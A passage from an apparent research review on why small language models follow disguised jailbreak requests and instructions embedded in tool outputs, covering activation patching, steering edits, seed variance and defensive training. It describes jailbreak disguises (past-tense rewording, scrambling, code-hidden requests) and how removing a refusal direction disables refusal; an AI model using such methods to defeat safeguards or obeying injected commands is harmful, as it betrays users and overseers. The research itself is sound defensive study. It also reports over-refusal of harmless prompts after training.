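Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose a model has only two numbers per token, with h = (1, 4), hᴰ = (6, 2) and d = (1, 0). Swapping the role component gives (6, 4), and swapping the rest gives (1, 2).

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Layer | Flips, role only | Margin shift, role only | Flips, rest only | Margin shift, rest only | Flips, whole state | Margin shift, whole state |
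|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0.08 | 0% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0% | 0.11 | 0% | 0.12 | 0% | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.84 | 0% | 0.41 | 0% | 1.21 |
| 18 | 82% | 28.51 | 4% | 5.23 | 100% | 34.42 |
| 20 | 96% | 33.26 | 6% | 6.81 | 100% | 41.05 |
| 22 | 98% | 38.64 | 7% | 7.52 | 100% | 47.11 |

At layers 18 to 22, changing the role component flipped 82% to 98% of choices, while changing the rest of the activation flipped only 4% to 7%. The role component is a single direction in a 3,584-dimensional space, but it accounted for more than 80% of the shift. At layers 8 to 16, changing it flipped no choices, although probes can already read source role there. Yu and colleagues describe this as a gap between a readable signal and an actionable one.

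But the lack of flips at the early layers doesn't show that the model ignores its role signal there, because swapping the whole state at those layers flipped nothing either. The patch changes only the last position, so the request to compute a sum is intact at the earlier positions, where later layers can read it. The model could be using role information at those positions.

A bigger problem, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the donor and recipient prompts need different tools. Both prompts are requests the user wants carried out, so they have the same source role. If d captured only source role, the two prompts would have nearly the same value along d, and the swap would have almost no effect. The large effect suggests that d also reflects something else, perhaps which action the model is about to take. A cleaner test would use the same command in both prompts, as the user's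 request in the donor and as a line in an email in the recipient.

Another of their experiments comes closer to real embedded instructions. They paired runs from the AgentDojo benchmark that had the same user task and the same kind of tool output. In one run of each pair, the agent had followed the embedded instruction, and in the other it had resisted. Copying the layer 20 state from the run that followed into the one that resisted produced a following rate of 65.4%, while the reverse swap produced a rate of 15.2%. Random replacements in the resisting runs gave about 6%, so the content of the copied state mattered. However, that state contains everything that differs between the two runs, possibly including a decision the model has already made.

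### Comparing the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models

Yu and colleagues also ran the two-tool task on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers like the 7-billion-parameter model. They swapped whole states.

| Layer | Flips, 1.5B | Flips, 7B | Margin shift, 1.5B | Margin shift, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0% | 0% | 0.3 | below 0.3 |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 75% | 100% | 25.5 | 34.4 |
| 22 | 100% | 100% | 28.9 | 47.1 |

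The flip rate rose sharply between layers 16 and 18 in both models. It reached 100% at layer 18 in the larger model and by layer 22 in the smaller one. The smaller model has no reported figures between those two layers, so its delay may be shorter than four layers. Because the models are equally deep, comparing them can't test whether small models have too few layers to act on what they recognise.

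The second comparison used an edit that needs no donor. Let μ be the average value along d for harmless prompts. If an activation's value exceeds μ, the edit subtracts λ times the excess:

h ← h − λ · max(0, h · d − μ) · d

With λ = 1, the edit lowers the value to the harmless average. A larger λ pushes it below that average. The table shows the share of 100 embedded instructions that each model followed.

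| Strength λ | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 46% | 34% |
| 4 | 38% | 32% |
| 8 | 38% | 28% |
| 16 | 36% | 30% |
| 32 | 26% | 28% |

At the highest strength, the larger model's following rate fell by 20 percentage points, from 46% to 26%. The smaller model's fell by 6 points, which is within sampling error. These results don't show that the role signal drives behaviour only in the larger model, because the two drops differ by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 18 if we treat the four rates as independent. At λ = 8, the drops were almost the same, at 8 and 6 points.

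Even a precisely measured difference between these two models would not show that size caused it. One of any two models will respond more to an edit, and the cause could be anything that differs between them, including their post-training or the random choices made in training. The researchers also edited different layers, 24 in the larger model and 22 in the smaller one. Separating size from these other causes requires testing models of several sizes in more than one family, ideally with several training seeds at each size.

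Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, came closer to such a design, though for a different behaviour. They tested whether eight models from two families abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and looked for a direction that separates giving in from holding firm. The direction reached their threshold, an AUROC of 0.70, in all three models with at least 7 billion parameters and in none of the five smaller ones. They then removed the direction from three models.

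| Model | AUROC | Change in rate of giving in | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B was the only model in which the edit clearly worked. But the interval for the 1.5-billion-parameter model includes a drop of 4.8 points, so the edit may have worked equally well there. The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B is clearer, but those models are about the same size.

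Studies that add a direction to activations also disagree on how model size changes the effect. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that a refusal direction had less effect as models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, but they fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to only three models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the Pythia family, where the average effect roughly tripled between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The two studies tested different behaviours with different methods, so neither trend can be treated as a general rule about whether larger models are easier or harder to change with such edits.

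### How edits mislead

#### Dormant pathways

An edit can create an effect that the model would never produce without it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens when researchers patch a single direction. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first differs between the donor and recipient prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second affects the answer but is the same in both prompts, so the pathway through it is dormant.

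If the recipient is (0, 0) and the donor is (1, 0), copying the whole state gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. But copying only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, gives (0.5, 0.5). This changes the second number, which may change the answer. A researcher who ran only the diagonal patch might conclude that the model stores the relevant information along that direction.

Comparing each partial patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place helps catch this. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effects of perpendicular components add up, approximately, to the effect of the whole. A component can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining components have the opposite effect overall. When they trained directions to change the output as much as possible, the directions had a larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places in six small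 models. The largest possible excess also tended to grow with model size, so a direction trained this way could seem more important in a large model merely because the possible excess is larger.

The role component in Qwen2.5-7B passes this check. At layers 18 to 22, it had less effect than the whole state, and the effects of the two components added up to within 3% of the whole state's effect. Yu and colleagues also computed the direction from averages rather than training it to change the output, which makes it less likely that the component's effect would exceed the whole state's. But passing doesn't prove that the direction represents source role, because the check measures only the size of an effect.

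#### Oversized edits

Large edits can push activations far outside their normal range. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied one edit that made a Qwen model convert verbs to the past tense and another that made a Llama model translate into Spanish. The edits were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations when it was doing the task naturally and when it wasn't. Edits the size of that difference had little effect. The strongest edit in the comparison of Qwen2.5 models raises a similar concern. At λ = 32, it moves an activation from 1 unit above the harmless average to 31 units below it.

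Even mixing parts of two normal states can produce an abnormal one. If a model's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such departures are common. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate hidden pathways. The normal range differs between models, so a comparison of models of different sizes should measure each edit relative to the model's own range.

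#### Position and source

Editing activations at the wrong position can make an important signal appear to have no effect. In 96 AgentDojo runs, Yu and colleagues reduced the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B followed embedded commands from 84.4% to 31.3% by editing activations at the last token before the agent's next action, and to 28.1% by editing them at the embedded command. The same edit at a random position reduced the rate only to 83.3%.

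The best layer also depended on the length of the run. In runs of three or more steps, the following rate was 38.6% with an edit at layer 20 and 84.1% with an edit at layer 24. Editing the whole tool output instead of one token removed most of this difference across the full set of runs.

The role direction from the simple prompts also transferred poorly to attacks in AgentDojo's Slack application, where the edit lowered the following rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A direction computed from Slack runs lowered it to 21.2%, but that direction separates runs in which the agent followed the command from runs in which it resisted, so it may reflect many things besides source role. The direction from the simple prompts is more likely to represent source role, and its minimal effect on these attacks weakens the case that the simple experiments explain them.

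#### Edits that do nothing

Removing one direction and seeing no change doesn't prove that the model can do without the information, because the information may remain along other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". Researchers can check whether the information remains by training a new probe after the removal.

Null results are even weaker when the sample is small. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) switched off three features that had become more active in successful attacks on Llama 2 7B, but this did not restore refusal in any of four cases. An edit that works in a third of cases would still fail in all four about 20% of the time.

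### Strengthening the signal in a small model

According to the abstraction account, small models follow more reworded requests because their harm signal is weaker. If this is right, editing a small model's activations to strengthen that signal to a large model's level should make it follow these requests no more often than the large model does.

Researchers can't simply copy activations from the large model, because the two models have different widths and their directions don't correspond. They can, however, match the relative strength of the signal. For each model, let v be a harm direction of length 1, and let a and b be the average values along v for plain harmless and plain harmful requests. The signal strength for a request with activations x is

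s = (v · x − a) / (b − a)

A value of 0 is typical of plain harmless requests and 1 of plain harmful ones. If a reworded request has a strength of s_S in the small model and s_L in the large one, the edit to the small model is

x ← x + (s_L − s_S)(b − a)v

where a, b and v all come from the small model. This gives the request the same relative strength in both models and usually keeps the edit within the small model's normal range.

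The experiment would then have five steps:

1. Choose several sizes from one family in which the smaller models follow more reworded requests. Without such a gap, there is nothing for the account to explain.
2. In each model, lower the signal on plain harmful requests from 1 to 0 and check that refusals fall. If they don't, the edit is using a direction, layer or position that has no effect on refusal.
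3. Measure s for harmful and harmless reworded requests. If the small models' signals are already as strong as the large model's, the account fails here.
4. Apply the edit to every reworded request, harmless ones included, and measure following and refusal again.
5. Repeat with random directions of the same length, and with the correct edits assigned to the wrong requests.

The share of the gap that closes is

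(F_S − F_edited) / (F_S − F_L)

where F is the following rate. Suppose the small model follows 60% of harmful reworded requests and the large one 30%. If the edit lowers the small model's rate to 36%, it closes 24 / 30, or 80%, of the gap. If a random edit lowers the rate to 57%, it closes 10%, so most of the effect depends on the direction.

The harm direction should come from the end of the user's instruction, where earlier work found it to be distinct from refusal. Otherwise, the edit might simply add a refusal signal, which would make the small model refuse more requests whether or not it detected harm. After the edit, the small model should also refuse harmless reworded requests about as rarely as the large model does.

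If the small model still follows many more requests when the signals match, the weak-link account fits better. Testing several edit strengths would show how often each model refuses at each level of recognition, and would also reveal edits that are too strong. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the effect of an edit first rises with its strength and then falls.

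The reverse edit, weakening the large model's signal to the small model's level, is just as important. It should make the large model follow about as many requests as the small model does. If strengthening works but weakening doesn't, a stronger signal is enough to make the small model refuse, but the large model must have some other way to recognise or refuse these requests.

For embedded instructions, the researchers would use a role direction to strengthen the signal that marks a command as data. A lower following rate wouldn't by itself show that this worked, because the edit might just stop the agent from acting. A stricter test could follow Shih and colleagues, who edited a stored value partway through a puzzle and found that the model applied the next move to the edited value on 80% to 91% of items. Similarly, the assistant handling the picnic email should no longer send the reply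 to everyone, but it should still mention the line about lunch in its summary and send the reply when the office worker asks for it directly.

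## Designing a fair comparison of training strategies

If small models follow disguised instructions because they abstract poorly, training them to abstract better should make them follow fewer of those instructions. Researchers have to run this experiment themselves, because comparing already released models can't establish whether poor abstraction is the cause.

### What changes along with size

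Released models differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of training strategies. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) note in *DataDecide* that these models vary in data, optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and design all at once. Even the Qwen3 models, which share one corpus, were trained differently, because the six smaller ones learned from the outputs of the two flagships. Developers may also put less work into the safety of small models, and outsiders usually can't check whether they did.

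Models of different sizes cannot have both the same number of pretraining tokens and the same number of tokens per parameter. The Qwen3 models all trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 per parameter for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and about 1,100 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Magnusson and colleagues instead gave each of their models 100 tokens per parameter, so their larger models trained on more text. A difference between their small and large models could therefore come from size, data or both. One could try to separate the two effects by comparing a finished small model with a large one partway through training, after the same number of tokens, but the large model's learning rate would not yet have come down.

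| Factor | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, tokeniser, general design | Hold fixed | Families differ in all of these |
| Learning rate and batch size in pretraining | Set by one rule for every size | A single value would suit some sizes better than others |
| Number of post-training examples and refusals | Hold fixed | More refusals could explain a lower following rate |
| Test prompts, judge, sampling settings | Hold fixed | Each can shift the measured rate |
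| Model size and training strategy | Vary | These are the subject of the experiment |
| Pretraining run and post-training seed | Repeat | Repeats show how much results vary by chance |

### How much depends on chance

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026) measured the last row of this table. The researchers started from DataDecide's base models with 1 billion parameters, which cover 25 "data recipes", or ways of selecting and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. They gave all 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests and used a guard model, WildGuard, to judge which answers were refusals.

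The researchers then calculated each model's non-refusal rate for every request and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that both models fail to refuse the same requests.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
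| Neither | 0.779 |

Two models from the same pretraining run are weak against nearly the same requests. Comparing models from separate runs of the same recipe lowers the correlation between their weaknesses by 0.173, and comparing models from different recipes lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

Reusing a seed doesn't remove this variation. The researchers pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, barely above the 0.814 for models trained with the same recipe from different seeds. Computation on graphics chips isn't perfectly repeatable, and tiny differences grow over a long run. Two training strategies therefore have the same starting point only if researchers apply both to the same finished base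 model.

Two models could fail equally often but on different requests. For example, each could answer 30% of the requests, with few of them in common. The table splits the variance in models' average non-refusal rates into three sources. The first row adjusts for WildGuard's errors, and the other rows use the judges' labels without adjustment.

| Requests and judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
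|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful, WildGuard (adjusted) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Disguised harmful, Qwen3Guard | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless, WildGuard | 12% | 72% | 16% |

By WildGuard's labels, the recipe explains the largest share of the variation in how often disguised requests succeed (49%), but it has little influence on which requests succeed. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 12% to 70%, and with another judge the pretraining run has the largest share. It is safer to conclude that chance accounts for a large part of the variation than to rank the three sources.

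### The same test at smaller sizes

The researchers repeated the experiment on models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, using one data recipe, three pretraining runs and four post-training seeds at each size.

| Parameters | Average non-refusal | Range over 12 models | Requests always refused | Correlation, same run | Correlation, new run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4% | 74.6–80.5% | 0% | 0.988 | 0.784 |
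| 300 million | 70.3% | 63.5–77.5% | 0.7% | 0.981 | 0.770 |
| 1 billion | 49.1% | 46.2–51.9% | 11.6% | 0.985 | 0.814 |

The correlations show that the pretraining run has an effect at more than one model size. The non-refusal rates support the behaviour claim. The models share a data recipe and post-training, but all 24 smaller models refused less often than every 1-billion-parameter model, which chance differences between runs can't easily explain.

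The largest models saw nearly seven times as much pretraining text as the smallest. The averages by size also cover only disguised requests, so the smaller models may have learned less about refusing requests in general, including plainly worded ones. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. People checked WildGuard's labels only for 1-billion-parameter models, where they agreed with 53% of its non-refusal verdicts on disguised requests. Correcting for this lowers the average over the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%, and nobody knows how large the correction should be for smaller models. All three sizes are tiny by current standards, so the trend could stop or reverse among models with several billion parameters, as it does in some of the families that other researchers have tested.

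### Why one model per strategy is not enough

Suppose a team trains one model with strategy A and another with strategy B, each from its own pretraining run, and B's model answers 6 percentage points fewer disguised requests. Among the 150 models, a single model's average typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.4 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 3.4 × √2, or about 4.9 points, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9.5 points. When the researchers compared recipes using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

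Starting both strategies from the same base model removes part of this noise, but then the result may hold only for that base model. The most effective type of disguise also varies, especially between runs. The type that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. A strategy that defends against one model's worst weakness might therefore do little for a model from another run.

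Some effects are large enough that a single pair of models would probably reveal them. When the researchers replaced the safety examples in post-training with examples from other public sources, the average non-refusal rate for one recipe fell from 49% to 25%. But they could only tell that this drop was large relative to chance because they had trained several pairs.

If guard models vary from run to run as much as these models do, any one of the 6- to 7-point differences between small and large guards could be due to chance, although the agreement across three families makes that less likely.

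### A design with 72 models

A fair experiment on reworded requests could use three sizes, four strategies, three pretraining runs per size and two post-training seeds, which makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 models. It needs only nine base models, because every base model goes through all four strategies. The strategies could be:

1. Plain: examples of harmful requests to refuse and harmless ones to answer, all in plain wording.
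2. Varied: the same requests, harmful and harmless, in many different wordings.
3. Linked: the plain examples, with an added training objective that ties the model's harm signal to its refusal signal.
4. Distilled: the plain requests, with a larger model's answers.

The numbers of examples and refusals should match across strategies, which is difficult. When the researchers swapped the safety data, they kept the total at 110,800 examples and the refusals of harmful requests at 52,123. But the original data also contained 10,087 refusals of harmless requests, and the replacement contained none. That difference could explain the drop from 49% to 25%, but so could many others.

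#### The interaction to estimate

A varied-wording strategy might help models of every size, which wouldn't explain why sizes differ. The surface-cue account predicts that it helps small models more. The quantity to estimate is therefore an interaction between size and strategy:

I = (F_small,plain − F_small,varied) − (F_large,plain − F_large,varied)

where F is the following rate. Suppose varied wording lowers the small models' rate from 70% to 45% and the large models' from 40% to 30%. Then I = 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. The interaction is also positive in log-odds (1.05 − 0.44 = 0.61), so the choice of scale doesn't affect the conclusion here.

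The training account instead predicts little or no gap between sizes under any one strategy.

A statistical model for the whole experiment would be

F = mean + size + strategy + size × strategy + run + run × strategy + seed

The run × strategy term allows a strategy to work better on some base models than on others. If there is no such effect, the differences between pretraining runs cancel out when strategies are compared on the same base models. If the differences between runs under one strategy are unrelated to those under another, they don't cancel at all. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for I in both cases, using the variation among the 150 models (standard deviations of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds).

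| Models per size and strategy | Run differences cancel | Nothing cancels |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one seed | ±8.2 points | ±13.4 points |
| Three runs, one seed | ±4.8 points | ±7.7 points |
| Three runs, two seeds | ±3.4 points | ±7.0 points |

It would be wise to plan for the larger margins, because much of what made a pretraining run distinctive depended on the safety data it later received. When the researchers changed that data, two models from the same run correlated at only 0.558, compared with 0.470 for models from different runs. These correlations concern which requests succeed, and overall rates may behave differently. The real margins would also be somewhat wider, because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary.

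The full design could detect the 15-point interaction in the example but might miss one of 5 points.

#### Cost

DataDecide has suitable base models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. The suite includes 14 sizes, but for models below 1 billion parameters, the second and third training runs stop at a quarter of the largest model's compute budget. That is more than enough to finish training a 150- or 300-million-parameter model, but not one close to 1 billion.

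Post-training and testing one model took the researchers about 16, 21 and 32 hours on a single H200 chip at the three model sizes. If all four strategies need about the same computing time, 24 models at each size would take about 1,650 chip-hours in total, or roughly nine days on a machine with eight chips. Pretraining would take far more computing, since a single run with 1 billion parameters took about 745 chip-hours.

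Repeated pretraining runs are scarce partly because they are expensive. *Pythia* (2023), an earlier suite of open models, includes one copy of each model because training with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

A strategy that changes pretraining would normally need its own base models. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used less compute by making six copies of one partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for another 500 million tokens, half a percent of the text in a full DataDecide run for a model of that size. Because all six copies share one earlier run, a comparison of strategies would need to repeat the procedure from several earlier runs.

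#### A cheaper version

If compute is limited, the margins suggest dropping the second post-training seed. This halves the compute and widens the larger margin only from 7.0 to 7.7 points, while dropping to a single pretraining run weakens the comparison much more.

The smallest version worth running has two sizes (150 million and 1 billion parameters), two strategies (plain and varied), three pretraining runs and one post-training seed. That makes 12 models and takes about 290 chip-hours, or a day and a half on eight chips. It estimates the same interaction with a margin of error of about 5 to 8 points. It can't show whether the effect changes steadily with size, and it tests only the surface-cue account.

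Another option is to use more runs of smaller models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters according to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025). With ten runs and one seed, the larger margin would shrink to about 4 points if these models vary as much as the 150 did. But many models this small might not understand the disguises at all.

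For embedded instructions, the strategies would instead differ in their examples about source role. The models would probably also have to be larger to do the tasks, and repeating pretraining at those sizes takes a lot of compute. Ten earlier runs of 7-billion-parameter models took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on the older A100 chip.

### What to measure

#### Disguises absent from training

Testing a model on new requests in a familiar disguise is too easy, because the model may have learned to refuse the disguise itself. For example, the original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, which also supplied 2,000 of the test requests. For models from the same pretraining run, replacing that data lowered the correlation to 0.390 on those requests, but only to 0.821 on requests from another source.

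Researchers should keep entire types of disguise out of training. Overlap can also enter through other training stages. In one study, researchers replaced the safety examples in one stage, but about 4% of the examples in the next stage still matched the removed requests. When preparing their test set, they discarded all requests that used the same disguise template if any of them overlapped with the training data.

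#### False refusals

Each disguise again needs harmless counterparts to measure false refusals, which takes more pretraining runs than measuring the following rate. On harmless requests, the pretraining run accounted for 72% of the variance, and the researchers calculated that reducing the standard error to 2 points would take six base models, compared with three for disguised harmful requests. An experiment with three runs could easily miss a modest rise in false refusals and make a strategy look better than it is.

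#### Task ability

A strategy can also lower the following rate by making a model less capable. Lu and colleagues tested instruction following, general knowledge and reasoning alongside refusal. Very small models get many such questions wrong however they are trained, so a right-or-wrong score may not show a loss of ability. It helps to also measure the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. Magnusson and colleagues found that, in small models, measures based on this probability predicted which data recipe would do best in larger models at least as well as accuracy did.

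#### Internal measures before and after training

Researchers should test each model after every stage of training, because models that behave alike after one stage may differ after the next. Lu and colleagues gave their six copies identical post-training. After the first stage, in which models learn from example answers, the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal. In the next stage, which trained them to prefer better answers over worse ones, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the copy trained on ordinary web text just before post-training, and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on safety-related text just before post-training.

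The internal measures should include abstraction scores, the strength of the harm signal on reworded requests, and the strength of the refusal signal. Researchers need to find the harm and refusal directions separately in each model. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, refusal directions from the same pretraining run were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.947, but those from different runs were nearly perpendicular (−0.021).

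Signals measured after post-training can help explain behaviour. In one experiment, researchers edited a model so that its refusal signal on each request was as strong, relative to its usual range, as in a model from another run. This moved its pattern of refusals 49% of the way towards the level of agreement seen between models from the same run. Assigning the values to the wrong requests made the two models' refusals agree less. Measurements on the base models gave almost no indication of which requests would later succeed, but they are still necessary as a baseline for measuring change.

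The order of changes matters as much as the final scores when testing whether weak abstraction causes small models to follow disguised instructions. The causal claim gains support if training on varied wording first raises the models' abstraction scores about harm, and following rates then fall most in the models whose scores rose most. Either change without the other would count against the claim.

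## What different training strategies have changed

Training can sharply reduce how often models follow disguised instructions, and afterwards small models have often followed them about as rarely as larger ones. In one study, the same method cut the average rate from 41% to 1% in a 2-billion-parameter model and from 48% to 5% in a 9-billion-parameter one. Results like this favour the training account, because small models can learn to refuse far more of these instructions than their original training taught them to.

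These results are weaker evidence about abstraction, because a model can also improve by memorising a disguise, refusing anything odd, or acting on harm it already recognised. It therefore matters a great deal whether a strategy still works on disguises that were not in the training data.

### Refusals in more varied wording

If models tie refusal to familiar words, one remedy is to train them on examples of refusing requests in other words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tested this remedy against a very simple disguise, which was to turn harmful requests into questions about the past. They reworded each of 100 requests 20 times and counted a request as followed if any rewording got a harmful answer. The disguise raised the share of requests followed from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o.

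They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and kept the other 50 requests for testing. They varied only the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

| Refusals in the training data | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Past-tense requests followed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
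| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The disguise stopped working, but when the training data included few ordinary conversations, the model also refused most of the harmless requests on similar topics. The test put new requests in the same disguise used in training, so the result doesn't show that the model would resist any other rewording.

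Later work trains for consistency instead of adding refusals by hand. In the method described in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the model first answers a plain request, and researchers then train it to give the same answer to a disguised version. One form of the training minimises

−log p(y | x′)

where y is the model's own answer to the plain request and x′ is the disguised one. This comes close to training abstraction directly, but only for the disguises in the training pairs. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) used 100 harmful requests with reworded versions for training and another 100 in the same format for testing, so it has the same limitation as the past-tense experiment.

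A stricter test would reword harmful requests in steps, each further from the training wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of why models refuse harmless prompts, used GPT-4o to rewrite phrases from harmful training data at three levels, from a close paraphrase to a bare statement of the aim. If the surface-cue account is right, small models should stop refusing at an earlier level than large ones when harmful requests are rewritten this way.

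Researchers can also vary the refusals used in training. *Refuse without Refusal* replaced a single stock refusal with 15 different phrasings. The models then answered more harmless prompts that sounded harmful, but they answered even more when the training answers gave only an explanation, with no refusal statement. Stock wording therefore explains only some of the false refusals.

### Several refusal signals instead of one

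Other strategies leave the wording alone and strengthen the step from recognition to refusal, as the weak-link account would recommend. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that removing a single direction can disable refusal. Their method builds backups in ten rounds:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
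2. Remove it, along with every direction found in earlier rounds, from the activations for harmful prompts at all layers and tokens.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Repeat with the newly trained model.

The removal step is h ← h − QQᵀh, where h is the list of activations and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything found so far.

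The method doesn't train on particular attacks, so all six kinds in the test were unseen in training. Coalson and Hong also tested four other training methods. Their five models include two sizes of Gemma 2, so this is one of the few comparisons of training strategies within a model family. In the table, "followed" is the average over the six attacks, and "answered" is the share of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the model answered.

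| Training | 2B followed | 9B followed | 2B answered | 9B answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.9% | 47.5% | 98% | 100% |
| Refusing partway through a harmful answer | 2.6% | 39.6% | 40% | 100% |
| Resisting altered token embeddings | 3.4% | 6.6% | 64% | 72% |
| Resisting altered activations | 3.3% | 3.2% | 76% | 74% |
| Refusing with one direction removed | 2.5% | 7.4% | 34% | 62% |
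| Refusing with all found directions removed | 1.1% | 4.6% | 88% | 76% |

Before the extra training, the larger model, with 9 billion parameters, followed more requests on average than the smaller one, but only because of one attack that scrambles the request. The larger model followed 82% of scrambled requests and the smaller one 21%. Across the other five attacks, the smaller model followed slightly more on average, 44.8% compared with 40.6%. The over-reading account predicts this pattern if the smaller model often failed to unscramble the text.

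After training, the smaller model's rate was lower than or about equal to the larger model's under every method. Having only 2 billion parameters evidently didn't prevent it from learning to refuse disguised requests. But with two of the methods, it also refused most of the harmless prompts. It refused far fewer of them with Coalson and Hong's own method, but that method's training data included 200 other prompts from the same collection.

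It isn't clear whether the smaller or larger model benefited more from the method. The rate of following disguised instructions fell by 39.8 percentage points in the smaller model and 42.9 in the larger one, but in log-odds the smaller model had the larger fall, 4.1 compared with 2.9.

With the backups, Llama 3 8B kept refusing as intended. Removing all ten directions raised its rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised the rate to 97% when each training round had removed only the newest direction. But the last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts, and the model still refused with all ten removed, so something else must also have produced the refusals. Coalson and Hong suggest a nonlinear mechanism that their search for directions can't detect.

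### Tying harm to refusal

The method from Chua and colleagues, called HARC, trains the harm and refusal signals to appear together. Let p_h be the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the harm direction, and p_r the similarity with the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

max(0, 0.5 − p_h) + max(0, 0.5 − p_r)

If p_h is 0.6 and p_r is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty rises when either signal is positive. A matching penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because models sometimes detect harm only after they start writing.

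Chua and colleagues tested HARC at two sizes in each of two model families, using four disguises absent from its training data. Their score is a judge's harmfulness rating rescaled from 0 to 1, not a share of requests.

| Model | All four disguises, before | After | Hidden in code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.350 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 | 0.064 | 0.688 | 0.242 |
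| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.632 | 0.133 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.523 | 0.148 | 0.632 | 0.438 |

The score fell further in the larger Llama model and in the smaller Qwen model, so the drop has no consistent relationship with size. Chua and colleagues write that larger models comply more with such attacks. The "before" scores fit that claim for the Llama pair, but the larger Qwen model had a lower average than the smaller one.

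Ordinary refusal examples account for much of the improvement. On three of the disguises, training on those examples, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless prompts, produced about 70% of HARC's full reduction in Llama 3.1 8B and half in Qwen2.5 7B, and linking the signals produced the rest.

The changes inside the models are more relevant to abstraction. After training, rephrasing a harmful request no longer suppressed the harm signal in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal was close to that of a plain harmful request, although the training data contained no such rephrasings. This is good evidence that training can make a model's representation of harm depend less on wording. However, the model still represented requests hidden in code as harmless. The penalty can amplify an existing harm signal but helps little where there is none.

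### Rewarding models for ignoring embedded text

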